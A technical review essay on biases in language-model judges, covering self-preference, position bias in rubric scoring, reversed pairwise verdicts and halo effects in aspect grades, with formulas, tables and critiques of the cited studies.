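Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared pairwise judges before and after alignment by measuring self-preference in the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. Each model compared its own answers with another model's and returned "A" or "B". The researchers gave the base models two worked examples in the prompt so that they would return a verdict, and averaged the probabilities over both answer orders.

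A model that usually prefers its own answers may simply write better ones. Chen and colleagues therefore had a panel of three stronger models judge the same pairs and defined self-preference as

$$\text{self-preference} = w_{\text{judge}} - w_{\text{panel}}$$

where w is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer wins. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, for example, preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time. The panel preferred them 54.5% of the time, so Qwen's self-preference was −2.2 points. In a check on 100 pairs, the panel agreed with human annotators on 74.

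On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, self-preference in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 25.6 points before alignment to 0.2 after. Alignment seems to have removed the bias in this model. The aligned models as a group were no more biased than the base models. Some base models already favoured their own answers, so alignment can't be the only source of self-preference.

That drop may instead mean that alignment made Llama 3.1 8B a more competent judge without making it fairer. A judge that guesses picks its own answers 50% of the time. If the panel picks them 25% of the time, the judge's measured self-preference is 25 points even though it doesn't favour itself. Weak models tend to write worse answers and judge less reliably, so the measure overstates their bias. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a tiny aligned model, scored 41.7 points when paired with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, about what guessing would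 produce if the panel rejected nearly all of its answers. Having the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B grade the same set of answers by other models would show how much of the base model's verdicts was noise.

The comparison covers only pairwise choices, and the stage-by-stage results in *From Leniency to Suspicion* cover only fact-checking labels. Neither study tests rankings, rubric levels or aspect grades, so these formats have the least before-and-after evidence from real judges.

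### Training a model to judge

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide a partial comparison in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, using their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, which covers twelve biases. They took pairs of answers with a known human preference and made irrelevant changes designed to bias a judge towards the worse answer, such as giving it a more confident tone or telling the judge that most people prefer it. The bias rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change.

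Three of the judges are reward models built on different versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The bias rate was 26.6% for the one built on the base model, 23.3% for the one built on Meta's aligned version, and 25.0% for the one built on Tülu 3 after its final reinforcement learning stage. If all three had the same reward-model training, the starting point made little difference. But reward models are trained on preferences, so even the one built on the base model is no longer an unaligned judge.

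Zhou and colleagues also tried to train the biases out of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested the stages of their method separately. In the supervised stage, the model imitated GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 examples per bias. In the reinforcement learning stage, it received a reward for each correct verdict on pairs that included tempting wrong answers.

| Extra training | Bias rate | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs |
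|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| Supervised stage only | 26.4% | 72.8% | 60.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 12.7% | 71.7% | 76.5% |
| Both, without the tempting answers | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Both | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |

The paper calls the model in the top row an "untrained base model", but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is already aligned, so the experiment can't show whether alignment caused the 26.9% rate. It does show that further training can remove much of an aligned judge's bias, and that most of the reduction comes from reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on judging correctly. Training on judging lowered the rate by 6.2 points even without the tempting answers. Under the full method, agreement with the reference verdicts on RewardBench rose from 68.3% to 79.7%, so the judge became more robust without getting worse at ordinary comparisons.

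The last two columns give some reason for doubt. A judge that had learned to ignore irrelevant features should do about equally well on the original and the altered pairs, but the fully trained judge did 5.3 points better on the altered ones. It may have learned to treat a confident tone or a list of citations as a sign of the worse answer, because such features usually appeared in the worse answer in its training data. The bias rate wouldn't show this, because it counts only correct verdicts that turn wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a similar overcorrection with lists and flattery. One could test for it by putting the confident tone on the better answer and checking whether the trained judge still picks it.

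## Rubric levels read as a multiple-choice list

A judge that scores a single answer against a rubric chooses from a list of score levels, usually 1 to 5, each with a description. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* treats this as a multiple-choice question and tests whether the judge's choice depends on where a level appears in the list. It did for all six judges, though the effect was tiny for one.

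### Ten orders for five levels

Position bias is harder to detect in a rubric than in a pairwise comparison. Suppose the levels run from 1 to 5 and a judge picks the fourth line 60% of the time. The judge may favour the fourth line or the number 4, or most of the answers may deserve a 4. If the levels always appear in the same order, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

The researchers therefore had each judge score every text ten times, with the levels in a different order each time. Five of the orders are rotations of the usual order (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on) and five are rotations of the reverse (5-4-3-2-1, 4-3-2-1-5 and so on), so each score appears in each position twice. A judge that goes only by the descriptions picks each position 20% of the time, even if it gives every text a 4.

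With three levels, the same method needs six orders. In the table below, the steady judge always gives a 2. For the wavering judge, 2 and 3 are equally suitable, so it gives whichever is listed first.

| Order of the levels | Steady judge | Wavering judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Score 2, position 2 | Score 2, position 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | Score 2, position 1 | Score 2, position 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | Score 2, position 3 | Score 3, position 1 |
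| 3, 2, 1 | Score 2, position 2 | Score 3, position 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | Score 2, position 1 | Score 2, position 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | Score 2, position 3 | Score 3, position 2 |

The steady judge picks each position twice, while the wavering judge picks the first position four times, the second twice and the third never. The wavering judge's average score of 2.5 fairly reflects its indecision, whereas the usual order alone would have given a 2.

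The forward rotations put every score in every position equally often, but they usually list each score before the next higher one. In the five forward rotations of a five-level rubric, 2 comes before 3 four times. A judge that picks whichever of two close scores is listed first would therefore still lean towards the lower one. Including the reversed orders cancels this bias.

### Six judges on four datasets

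The judges were two sizes each of the open-weight models GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3. They graded 320 chatbot answers from MT-Bench and 320 from Vicuna-Bench, 96 human-written stories on six criteria (the HANNA dataset) and 400 news summaries on four criteria (SummEval). The judges were instructed to write feedback before giving a score. The table gives the share of picks in the first and last positions for the two datasets with human ratings.

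| Judge | HANNA, first | HANNA, last | SummEval, first | SummEval, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4% | 18.9% | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.2% | 20.6% | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4% | 24.3% | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.3% | 24.9% | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.9% | 29.3% | 11.5% | 31.4% |

Gemma-3-27B leaned strongly towards the last position and GPT-OSS-20B towards the first, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Every result in the table except GPT-OSS-120B on HANNA, 11 of the 12, differs significantly from an even spread. But with 16,000 judgements on SummEval, even GPT-OSS-120B's slight unevenness on that dataset is significant, so the size of a lean matters more than its statistical significance.

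The paper describes the direction of each judge's position bias as consistent across datasets. That is true of the two strongest biases, but Gemma-3-12B favoured the last position on three datasets and the first on Vicuna-Bench, by 23.1% to 19.0%.

To separate position from content, the researchers fitted a model in which the appeal of level ℓ in position s, for text i, is a sum of three parts:

$$u_{i\ell s} = \gamma_{i\ell} + \beta_\ell + \alpha_s$$

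Here γ is how well the level fits the text, β is the judge's general preference for that score, and α is the effect of the level's position in the list. The standard deviation of α across positions was 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B. If two levels differ only in α, by 0.72, the judge picks the one with the higher α about twice as often as the other.

Most changes to the prompt did little to reduce the average spread of α. Telling the judge to ignore the order reduced it by 1%, and asking it to check the levels step by step reduced it by 8%. Writing the levels as continuous prose increased it by 21%, so the list layout isn't the cause. Adding worked examples for the two ends of the scale helped most, reducing the spread by a third.

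Raising the temperature made no difference either, perhaps because aligned models are so confident about labelled options. More reasoning did not reliably remove the bias. GPT-OSS-20B's bias on HANNA shrank when its reasoning effort went from low to medium, then grew slightly at high.

Reasoning reduces position bias more on exam questions than in rubric grading. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the correct answer to every MMLU question in each of the four positions and measured the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across positions. Asking models to think step by step cut the gap from 12.1 points to 2.7 for the largest Qwen3 model and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. Reasoning can find the one correct option in an exam question, but a text that falls between a 3 and a 4 has no single correct score, so position may still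 decide the choice however long the model reasons. The rubric judges also wrote feedback before they scored, which may already have given them some of the benefit of reasoning.

### From two levels to nine

The researchers repeated the test with two, three and nine levels. They compared the strength of the bias by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 when every pick falls on the same position:

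$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N(n-1)}}$$

where n is the number of levels, N is the number of judgements and χ² measures how far the picks depart from an even spread.

| Levels | Gemma-3-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.172 | 0.168 | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.049 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.066 | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.064 | 0.025 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.114 | 0.069 | 0.042 | 0.040 | 0.019 | 0.080 |
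| 9 | 0.220 | 0.158 | 0.065 | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.036 |

For most judges, the bias was weakest with three or five levels. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, whose bias was strongest at five. With two levels, a V of 0.172 corresponds to a split of about 59% to 41% between the positions. Splitting a rubric into pass-or-fail criteria therefore doesn't necessarily remove position bias, at least when the prompt lists the two outcomes with descriptions.

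On HANNA and SummEval, Gemma-3-27B's bias rises by roughly 50% between five levels and nine, from a five-level figure that works out at about 0.15. The paper reports that the bias roughly doubles, but its nine-level figure covers only these two datasets, where this judge was most biased anyway, while its figures for other numbers of levels cover all four.

### The order of the criteria

Many rubric prompts ask for scores on several criteria at once, so the criteria form a second list. For HANNA and SummEval, the researchers kept the 1-to-5 scale fixed and rotated the order of the criteria, using twelve orders for HANNA's six criteria and eight for SummEval's four. This prompt asked for scores but not feedback.

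They then tested whether a criterion's score depended on its position in the list by comparing scores for the same text. The score depended on position in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. On average, a criterion scored between 0.21 and 0.53 points higher in its best position than in its worst, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest gap was 0.80 points on the five-point scale, from Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval. The same judge scored the stories' engagement 0.52 points above its average for that criterion when engagement came first and 0.25 below when it came fourth.

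The order of the levels had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-120B's scores, but moving one criterion within the list shifted the average score it gave by as much as 0.54 points. Grading each criterion in a separate call would remove this second effect, because each call would contain only one criterion.

### Changed winners

Three of the datasets have four competing answers per prompt. The researchers ranked these answers by average score twice, once over the ten balanced orders and once over ten readings in the usual order. The top answer differed between the two rankings on 15% to 41% of prompts. GPT-OSS-20B produced both the lowest figure, on MT-Bench, and the highest, on SummEval.

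This matters to developers who generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one, or who use rubric scores as a training reward. But the paper goes too far in attributing all these changes to a cosmetic choice of order. At a temperature of zero, ten readings in the same order are almost identical, so the fixed-order averages stay close to whole numbers and the four answers must often tie. The balanced averages are fractions that break those ties, so some of the "changed" winners were probably already tied for first under the fixed order. This would help explain why GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, still changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts.

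### Averaging over several orders

Averaging over balanced orders cancels a constant preference for a position, but it doesn't necessarily make the scores agree better with human ratings. The researchers compared ten balanced orders, ten random orders and ten readings in the usual order, so that each method used the same number of calls.

Balanced orders gave a significantly higher correlation with the human ratings than the fixed order in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and never a significantly lower one. The largest gain was 0.083, for GPT-OSS-20B on SummEval. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the gain from ten, and five gave 87%, while running the judge ten times with the fixed order gave only 8%.

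Repeating the grading does not help, because a biased judge can be very consistent. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 but was among the most position-biased judges.

The paper concludes that averaging improves agreement with people mainly for strongly biased judges, but the pattern is inconsistent. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B was the most biased judge and gained 0.027, while the much less biased Qwen3.5-9B gained 0.050. Part of the benefit may come from finer scores. When a judge could give either 3 or 4, it gives a whole number under a fixed order but averages something like 3.5 when the order varies, which can match an average of human ratings more closely.

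In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) advise against listing rubric levels in a single random order because it often makes scores less accurate. Qwen3-8B's rank correlation with the reference scores fell on all four of their datasets, including a drop from 0.66 to 0.51 on one, although GPT-4o's rose on three. A single scrambled list has its own position bias and may be harder to follow. Averaging the scores from several differently ordered lists cancels much of that bias.

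### Reversed verdicts in pairwise comparison

In pairwise judging, researchers usually swap the order of the two answers and count how often the judge's preference changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) reports this test for eight judges on LLMBar's 419 misleading pairs. The weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, reversed its verdict in 32.0% of cases. The strongest group, four releases of MiniMax's M2 model, did so in 11.7% to 14.7% of cases, and the latest release had the highest rate of the four. Across all eight judges, the correlation between accuracy and reversal rate was −0.957, so more accurate judges reversed less often.

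Reversal rates are much higher with other judges and other pairs. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families compare answers to open-ended prompts. Verdicts reversed in 55.4% of cases overall, ranging from 42.1% for Qwen 2.5 to 78.8% for Gemma 2.

Not every reversal comes from position bias. Awuni and colleagues give the reversal rate for two simple kinds of judge:

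$$R_{\text{noise}} = 2p(1-p), \qquad R_{\text{position}} = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

The first judge has a stable preference but picks the preferred answer only with probability p on each reading. The second ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q. Noise alone can't produce a rate above 50%, so Gemma 2 must have been partly following position. A rate of 32% is ambiguous, because a purely noisy judge with p = 0.8 would also produce it.

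Noise is probably a small part of the explanation for Qwen3-1.7B. Yang and colleagues sampled repeated votes from their judges, and each Qwen3 model's errors had a correlation of at least 0.944 across those votes. At Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy of 46.3%, this implies that two votes on the same pair in the same order would differ only 1% to 3% of the time.

### Why the rates are on different scales

The 32% reversal rate and the 31.4% rate at which Gemma-3-27B picks the last position have different baselines, so their similarity doesn't show that the two judges are equally biased. An unbiased, perfectly consistent pairwise judge has a reversal rate of 0%. An unbiased rubric judge picks the last of five positions 20% of the time, so Gemma-3-27B's excess is 11.4 points.

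Even that excess doesn't show how many scores depend on the order. Suppose a judge wavers between two neighbouring levels on some texts and always picks the one listed later. Over the ten orders, it would pick the last position on those texts 40% of the time and the first position never. It would have to waver on 57% of texts for the last position's overall share to reach 31.4%. A judge that sometimes ignored the text and picked whichever level was listed last would reach the same share by doing so on only 14% of texts. The first position's share of 11.5% is closer to what the wavering judge would produce.

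Opposite biases also cancel out in position shares. If a judge favours the first position for half the texts and the last for the other half, the two positions get equal shares. A reversal rate avoids this because it counts every changed verdict.

The closest rubric equivalent to a reversal rate comes from Li, Dou and colleagues, who listed the levels from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5. Between 20% and 46% of scores changed, depending on the judge and dataset. These changes were usually small, whereas reversing a pairwise verdict changes the winner. In the worst case, Qwen3-8B changed 46.2% of its scores, by an average of about 1.1 points.

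Those figures also include some random variation, which can differ greatly between judges. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a related bias by reversing the numbering, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. After the scores were converted back to the usual scale, 19.2% of Gemma-4-31B's scores on SummEval and 18.1% of GPT-5.4's had changed. But when the judges repeated the original task, 2.3% of Gemma's scores and 13.8% of GPT-5.4's changed anyway, so reversing the numbering added 16.9 percentage points for Gemma and only 4.2 for GPT-5.4.

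### Whether alignment is a common cause

All six judges in the rubric study were aligned models, so the study shows that aligned judges have position bias but not what causes it. The bias differed in direction between judges, which counts against the simple explanation that alignment pushes every judge towards the same end of the list. Pairwise judges also differ in direction. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second.

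But alignment could still be the cause in each model. Itzhak and colleagues found that instruction tuning moved two models' belief bias in opposite directions, and it could affect position bias in a similar way. Alignment might also strengthen a lean a model had from pretraining. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B come from the same developer but behave differently, so even similar training needn't produce the same lean.

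A base model can have a position bias. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) tested models for several cognitive biases before and after tuning, and in one test the untuned DaVinci model almost always chose the last option, whatever the options were.

Later training can also matter. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the accuracy of RRM-7B, a pairwise reward model, varied between 29.6% and 75.8% on the same test depending on the order of the answers. The paper's own model, trained with the answers in random order, stayed stable. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomising the order. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also finds position bias in strong reward models and warns that RLHF could pass it on to the models they train.

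The ten-order method would work well for comparing a model before and after alignment. Researchers could drop the written feedback and read the probability that the base model and its aligned version assign to each score in every order. Fitting α to each model's probabilities would show whether alignment created the position bias, strengthened it or changed its direction.

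## Aspect grades and the halo effect

A judge that grades grammar, argument and structure separately returns three numbers, but all three may reflect the same general opinion of the text. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that superiors' ratings of a person's separate qualities, such as intelligence and leadership, were more closely correlated than the qualities themselves plausibly could be. He concluded that a general impression influenced every rating, and called this a halo.

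Language-model judges may also show the halo effect. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of research on judges, notes that they often conflate qualities such as fluency and relevance. If they do, aspect grades give readers less detail than they appear to.

### Why correlated grades prove little

People who argue well often organise their essays well, so a fair grader's marks for argument and structure will correlate. In the essay audit described below, the correlation between aspect grades ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across twelve judges and was 0.64 for human scores on the same essays. These correlations reflect real differences in essay quality as well as any halo effect.

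*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open language model, removes part of this problem. Qwen3-235B graded answers to 60,829 prompts for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. After the researchers subtracted the effects of the prompt and of the model that wrote the answer, instruction following still correlated at 0.75 with helpfulness, 0.68 with honesty and 0.64 with truthfulness. They concluded that one aspect was enough and kept only helpfulness. But a model that usually writes well can still write a bad answer, which may deserve low grades on all four aspects, so the remaining correlation could reflect a halo effect or accurate grading.

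### Twelve judges on 977 essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) also tried to remove the effect of each essay's quality. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, but the only record of the timing is in files that Sunkavalli controls.

Sunkavalli mainly used 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Graders score five competencies from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, for a total out of 1,000. The human scores came from essay-correction websites, which don't identify the raters. For a comparison with trained raters, Sunkavalli also used English essays from ASAP, a 2012 competition in automated scoring. Two raters scored each essay, and in essay sets 7 and 8 they also scored separate traits.

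The judges were twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. Each graded every Portuguese essay three times, returning all five grades in one reply each time. The 100-token limit on replies left no room to reason before grading.

Sunkavalli fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing exam scores, which separates the quality of an essay from the severity of its grader:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k$$

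The left side is the log-odds that the judge gives score level k instead of the level below. On the right, θ is the essay's quality, α the judge's severity, δ the difficulty of the competency, ρ an adjustment for the repetition, and τ the difficulty of reaching level k. The model predicts every grade from these terms. The residual is the actual grade minus the predicted grade, divided by the spread the model predicts.

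Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 on each of the five competencies, and the judge gives 160 on each. All five residuals are then positive. If a judge often errs in the same direction on every competency, its residuals will be correlated. The measure of halo is the average correlation over the ten pairs of competencies.

The twelve judges averaged 0.264, ranging from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. All six Claude models were between 0.15 and 0.22. Newer versions were not consistently better. Amazon's value rose from 0.25 for Nova Lite to 0.49 for Nova 2 Lite, while Meta's fell from 0.38 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick.

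Halo did not vary with severity. Nova 2 Lite graded 23 points below the human scores on average, while the harshest judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded 189 points below them and had a halo of 0.20. Severity varied by 219 points across the panel, but the correlation between each judge's totals and the human totals was between 0.47 and 0.56.

A judge's severity also depended on whether it graded the five competencies separately or gave one overall score. Sunkavalli asked eleven of the judges for a single score out of 1,000 on 125 of the essays. Compared with grading the competencies, this shifted severity by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores (about 140 points) in one direction and 0.41 (about 75 points) in the other, depending on the judge.

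### A comparison that reversed

The planned comparison was between the judges' halo on the Portuguese essays and the trained raters' halo on the English ones. The raters' halo was close to zero on set 7 and 0.26 on set 8. Four judges were above 0.26 and eight were below it. The judges' average was 0.116 higher than the raters' pooled value of 0.148, just over the margin of 0.10 that Sunkavalli had fixed in advance.

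The graders, essays and rubrics differed in this comparison, so Sunkavalli had eleven judges grade the traits of the English essays too, and analysed the judges and the human raters together.

| Essay set | Judges, range | Judges, median | Two human raters | Same raters, analysed without judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.00–0.07 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.26 |

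The measured halo in the human grades rose sharply once the judges were included in the analysis, although the grades themselves had not changed. No judge now had more halo than the human rater with the higher halo.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each grader's errors on four traits correlate at 0.50, and the analysis estimates an essay's quality by averaging all the grades. With two graders, half of the halo in that average comes from each grader, so subtracting the average from the grades removes much of the halo and lowers the measured correlation to 0.27. With thirteen graders, each grader's general impression has little influence on the average, and the measured correlation is 0.47. The Rasch model is more complicated than an average, but the number of graders should affect it in a similar way.

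The joint analysis may also be unfair to the human raters, because eleven of its thirteen graders are language models. If the models grade an essay similarly, the quality estimate will follow their grades, and a person who disagrees will have residuals in the same direction on every trait. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found evidence of such similarity in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, where judges agreed more with each other than with human grades on all seven test sets with multi-level criteria.

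Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether judges have more halo than people, and admits that the second check might not have happened if the original hypothesis had clearly failed. The reversal also means residual correlations from different studies can be compared only if the essays, traits and graders match. The figure of 0.264 describes these twelve judges on these essays, analysed together.

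### How much five linked grades are worth

Grading several aspects and averaging them should cancel some of the errors, but shared errors don't cancel. If n grades have equally large errors and every pair of errors correlates at r, the average is as precise as this number of independent grades:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

For five aspects and r = 0.264, this gives 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.264), or about 2.4.

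| Correlation between errors | Five aspects are worth | Upper limit with more aspects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | none |
| 0.15 | 3.1 | 6.7 |
| 0.264 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 0.49 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The last column is 1/r. At Nova 2 Lite's correlation, a rubric with fifty aspects would be worth about two independent grades.

This calculation treats the residuals as errors, which is not always right. If a judge correctly grades an essay higher than the other graders did, its residuals will also correlate.

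For a student deciding what to work on, the differences between the grades matter more than their average. Suppose an essay deserves 80 out of 100 for grammar and 40 for argument. A judge with a good impression of the essay might add 10 to both, which leaves the gap at 40. Another judge might move each grade halfway towards an overall impression of 60, giving 70 and 50 and shrinking the gap to 20. The second error does more harm to the feedback, but the residual correlation mainly detects the first and could miss much of the second.

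### Grades pulled by other qualities

In *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, Li and Chaturvedi (2026) designed a test called CorrGap for the second kind of error. It uses texts that people have graded on several qualities. To test a judge on the relevance of summaries, for example, the researchers take all the summaries with the same human relevance score. They put the half whose relevance differs most from their other qualities in one group and the rest in another, then do the same for every other relevance score.

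A judge that grades relevance independently should match the human relevance scores about equally well in both groups. If fluency or coherence pulls its grades, it will do worse on the summaries where those qualities diverge from relevance. CorrGap is the difference between the two correlations:

$$\text{CorrGap} = \big|\,\text{corr}_{\text{similar}} - \text{corr}_{\text{divergent}}\,\big|$$

As a check, the researchers applied the measure to FactScore, a method that splits a summary into small facts and looks for each one in the source, so coherence and style have little chance to affect the result. On factual consistency, FactScore's gap was 5.0 to 5.9 points (hundredths of a correlation) with three different models, and none of the gaps was statistically significant. When the same models wrote a short analysis and then gave a grade, the gap was 12.0 to 22.4 points and always significant.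 Because the formula takes the absolute value, random variation alone produces a positive gap, so the first 5 or 6 points may be noise.

Li and Chaturvedi then tested ten models on news summaries, review summaries, stories and conversations. They compared three ways of grading: an immediate score, an analysis followed by a score, and a debate between a grader and a critic. Average gaps ranged from 11.9 to 21.7 points. Every model had significant gaps on some qualities, and in each of those cases it did worse on the divergent texts. Larger models were usually more accurate but didn't reliably have smaller gaps.

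Errors in the human grades could instead explain the judge's lower accuracy on the divergent group. One wrong grade from an annotator can put a text in that group, where even a judge that grades each aspect independently would seem less accurate. Li and Chaturvedi found that annotators agreed about equally well on both groups, which counts against this explanation, though agreement wouldn't reveal a halo effect that the annotators share.

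The judges' written analyses show one way that one quality can affect the grade for another. When Llama 3.3 70B graded a summary for relevance alone, its analysis included the criticism that the text was disjointed, which is a matter of coherence. The researchers' correction, DimCheck, uses a model to delete such passages from the analysis, one unrelated quality at a time, before the judge grades again. In 85% to 95% of samples, depending on the judge, human annotators agreed with DimCheck on whether the analysis contained unrelated evidence.

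Averaged over three judges, DimCheck reduced the gap from 16.9 to 14.8 points and left accuracy unchanged. Telling the judges to ignore other qualities had no effect on the average gap. Since most of the gap remained after DimCheck, the written analysis is probably not the main way other qualities influence the grade. The judge still sees the whole text when it grades again.

### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

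A simpler remedy is to ask for each grade in a separate call. Sunkavalli tried this on 125 Portuguese essays with six of the cheaper judges. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six judges. By the formula above, the five grades were equivalent to 2.2 independent grades before the change and 3.0 after it.

Some of that improvement may come from random variation. The judges ran at a temperature of 0.7, so their grades varied from one call to the next. When a single call grades all five aspects, this variation can raise all five grades together, whereas in separate calls it affects each grade independently. Sunkavalli also doesn't report whether the separate grades matched the human ones better. Separate calls do, however, remove the effect of criterion order.

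Li and Chaturvedi's results are less encouraging, because their judges graded each quality in a separate call and still had the gaps described above. When three judges graded all the qualities together instead, the average gap rose from 16.4 to 20.5 points for Qwen3-32B, rose slightly for Llama 3.3 70B and fell slightly for Gemma-3-27B. Accuracy barely changed for any of them. Even with separate calls, where one grade can't influence the next, bad prose can still influence a grade for relevance.

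Rao and Callison-Burch ran the largest comparison of the two methods. Three fast, low-priced judges graded 1,021 texts from seven human-graded benchmarks. Grading one criterion at a time took 5,003 requests, one for each combination of text and criterion, and grading the whole rubric at once took 1,021, one for each text. In the last two columns, a positive number means that separate grading was more accurate.

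| Judge | Cost, separate | Cost, whole rubric | Effect of separating, all texts | Effect without learner essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | −1.5 points | +0.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | −1.4 points | +0.7 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | −0.3 points | −1.2 points |

Grading each criterion separately needed almost five times as many requests as grading them together, but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Most of the cost comes from the text the judge writes, and the judge has to reason about and explain every criterion under either method. Some providers also charge less for instructions repeated across requests.

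Grading aspects separately did not improve accuracy overall. In four of the 27 comparisons across benchmarks and judges, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. Whole-rubric grading was more accurate in two of these, by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini, both on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners graded on six traits. Separate grading was more accurate in the other two, by 5.3 points for Luna on long answers to everyday questions and by 4.5 for Gemini on HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot replies. Only the two ELLIPSE results remained significant after the main correction for multiple comparisons.

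The ELLIPSE result seems to reflect severity more than better discrimination between traits. Luna's grades for these essays were 1.28 levels too low when it graded one trait at a time, and 1.05 levels too low when it used the whole rubric. Its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. A halo might produce this pattern by making the grades for different traits more alike, but this is only a guess, because the paper doesn't report how the traits correlated under each method.

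Switching between the two methods changed 12% to 24% of verdicts, depending on the judge, whereas repeating identical whole-rubric requests changed 7% to 14%. The whole-rubric runs took place eight days after the others, so an unannounced model update could account for part of the difference.

Accuracy is also an imperfect test of whether a judge separates aspects, because the human grades may show a halo effect too. In HelpSteer2, the human grades for correctness and overall helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94. A judge that distinguished the two might give more informative grades but match the human grades less well. Aspect grades can also be less reliable than overall ones. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) found that human raters of learner essays agreed more on a single overall score than on separate aspects.

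A model that reads a whole rubric at once can still give accurate aspect grades. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested two decision models, which read all the criteria together and return probabilities for the permitted answers without writing any text. One of them, Perplexity's Decider, matched the human grade on ELLIPSE exactly in 51.0% of cases, while individual human raters matched the average of their colleagues in 51.4%. The researchers have no explanation for this result, and the Decider had extra training for classification, so the result is weak evidence of how an ordinary judge would do.

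### Possible origins of the halo

All three studies used aligned language-model judges, so their results don't show that alignment caused the halo. Sunkavalli's human raters also had correlated residuals, so a grader can show this pattern without preference tuning. Judges might have learned it in pretraining from human reviews, in which praise for one quality often spreads to the rest. But the pattern could have different causes in people and models, and preference tuning, which uses single overall choices, remains a plausible contributor.

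*Multi-Crit* (2025) tests judges that grade responses involving images, including three models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning with a reward for overall accuracy. The training improved their reasoning but made them less sensitive to cases where one answer was better on one criterion and worse on another. This suggests that training on a single overall reward can weaken a judge's ability to assess criteria separately. But the reward was for accuracy, not human preference, so the result doesn't test preference tuning directly.

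*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) tried using unaligned models to grade items on individual criteria. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B scored the same items on 24 criteria with identical prompts. The researchers first checked whether each model could tell coherent text from scrambled text. The base models failed this check, so the researchers did not attribute any difference between the versions to post-training.

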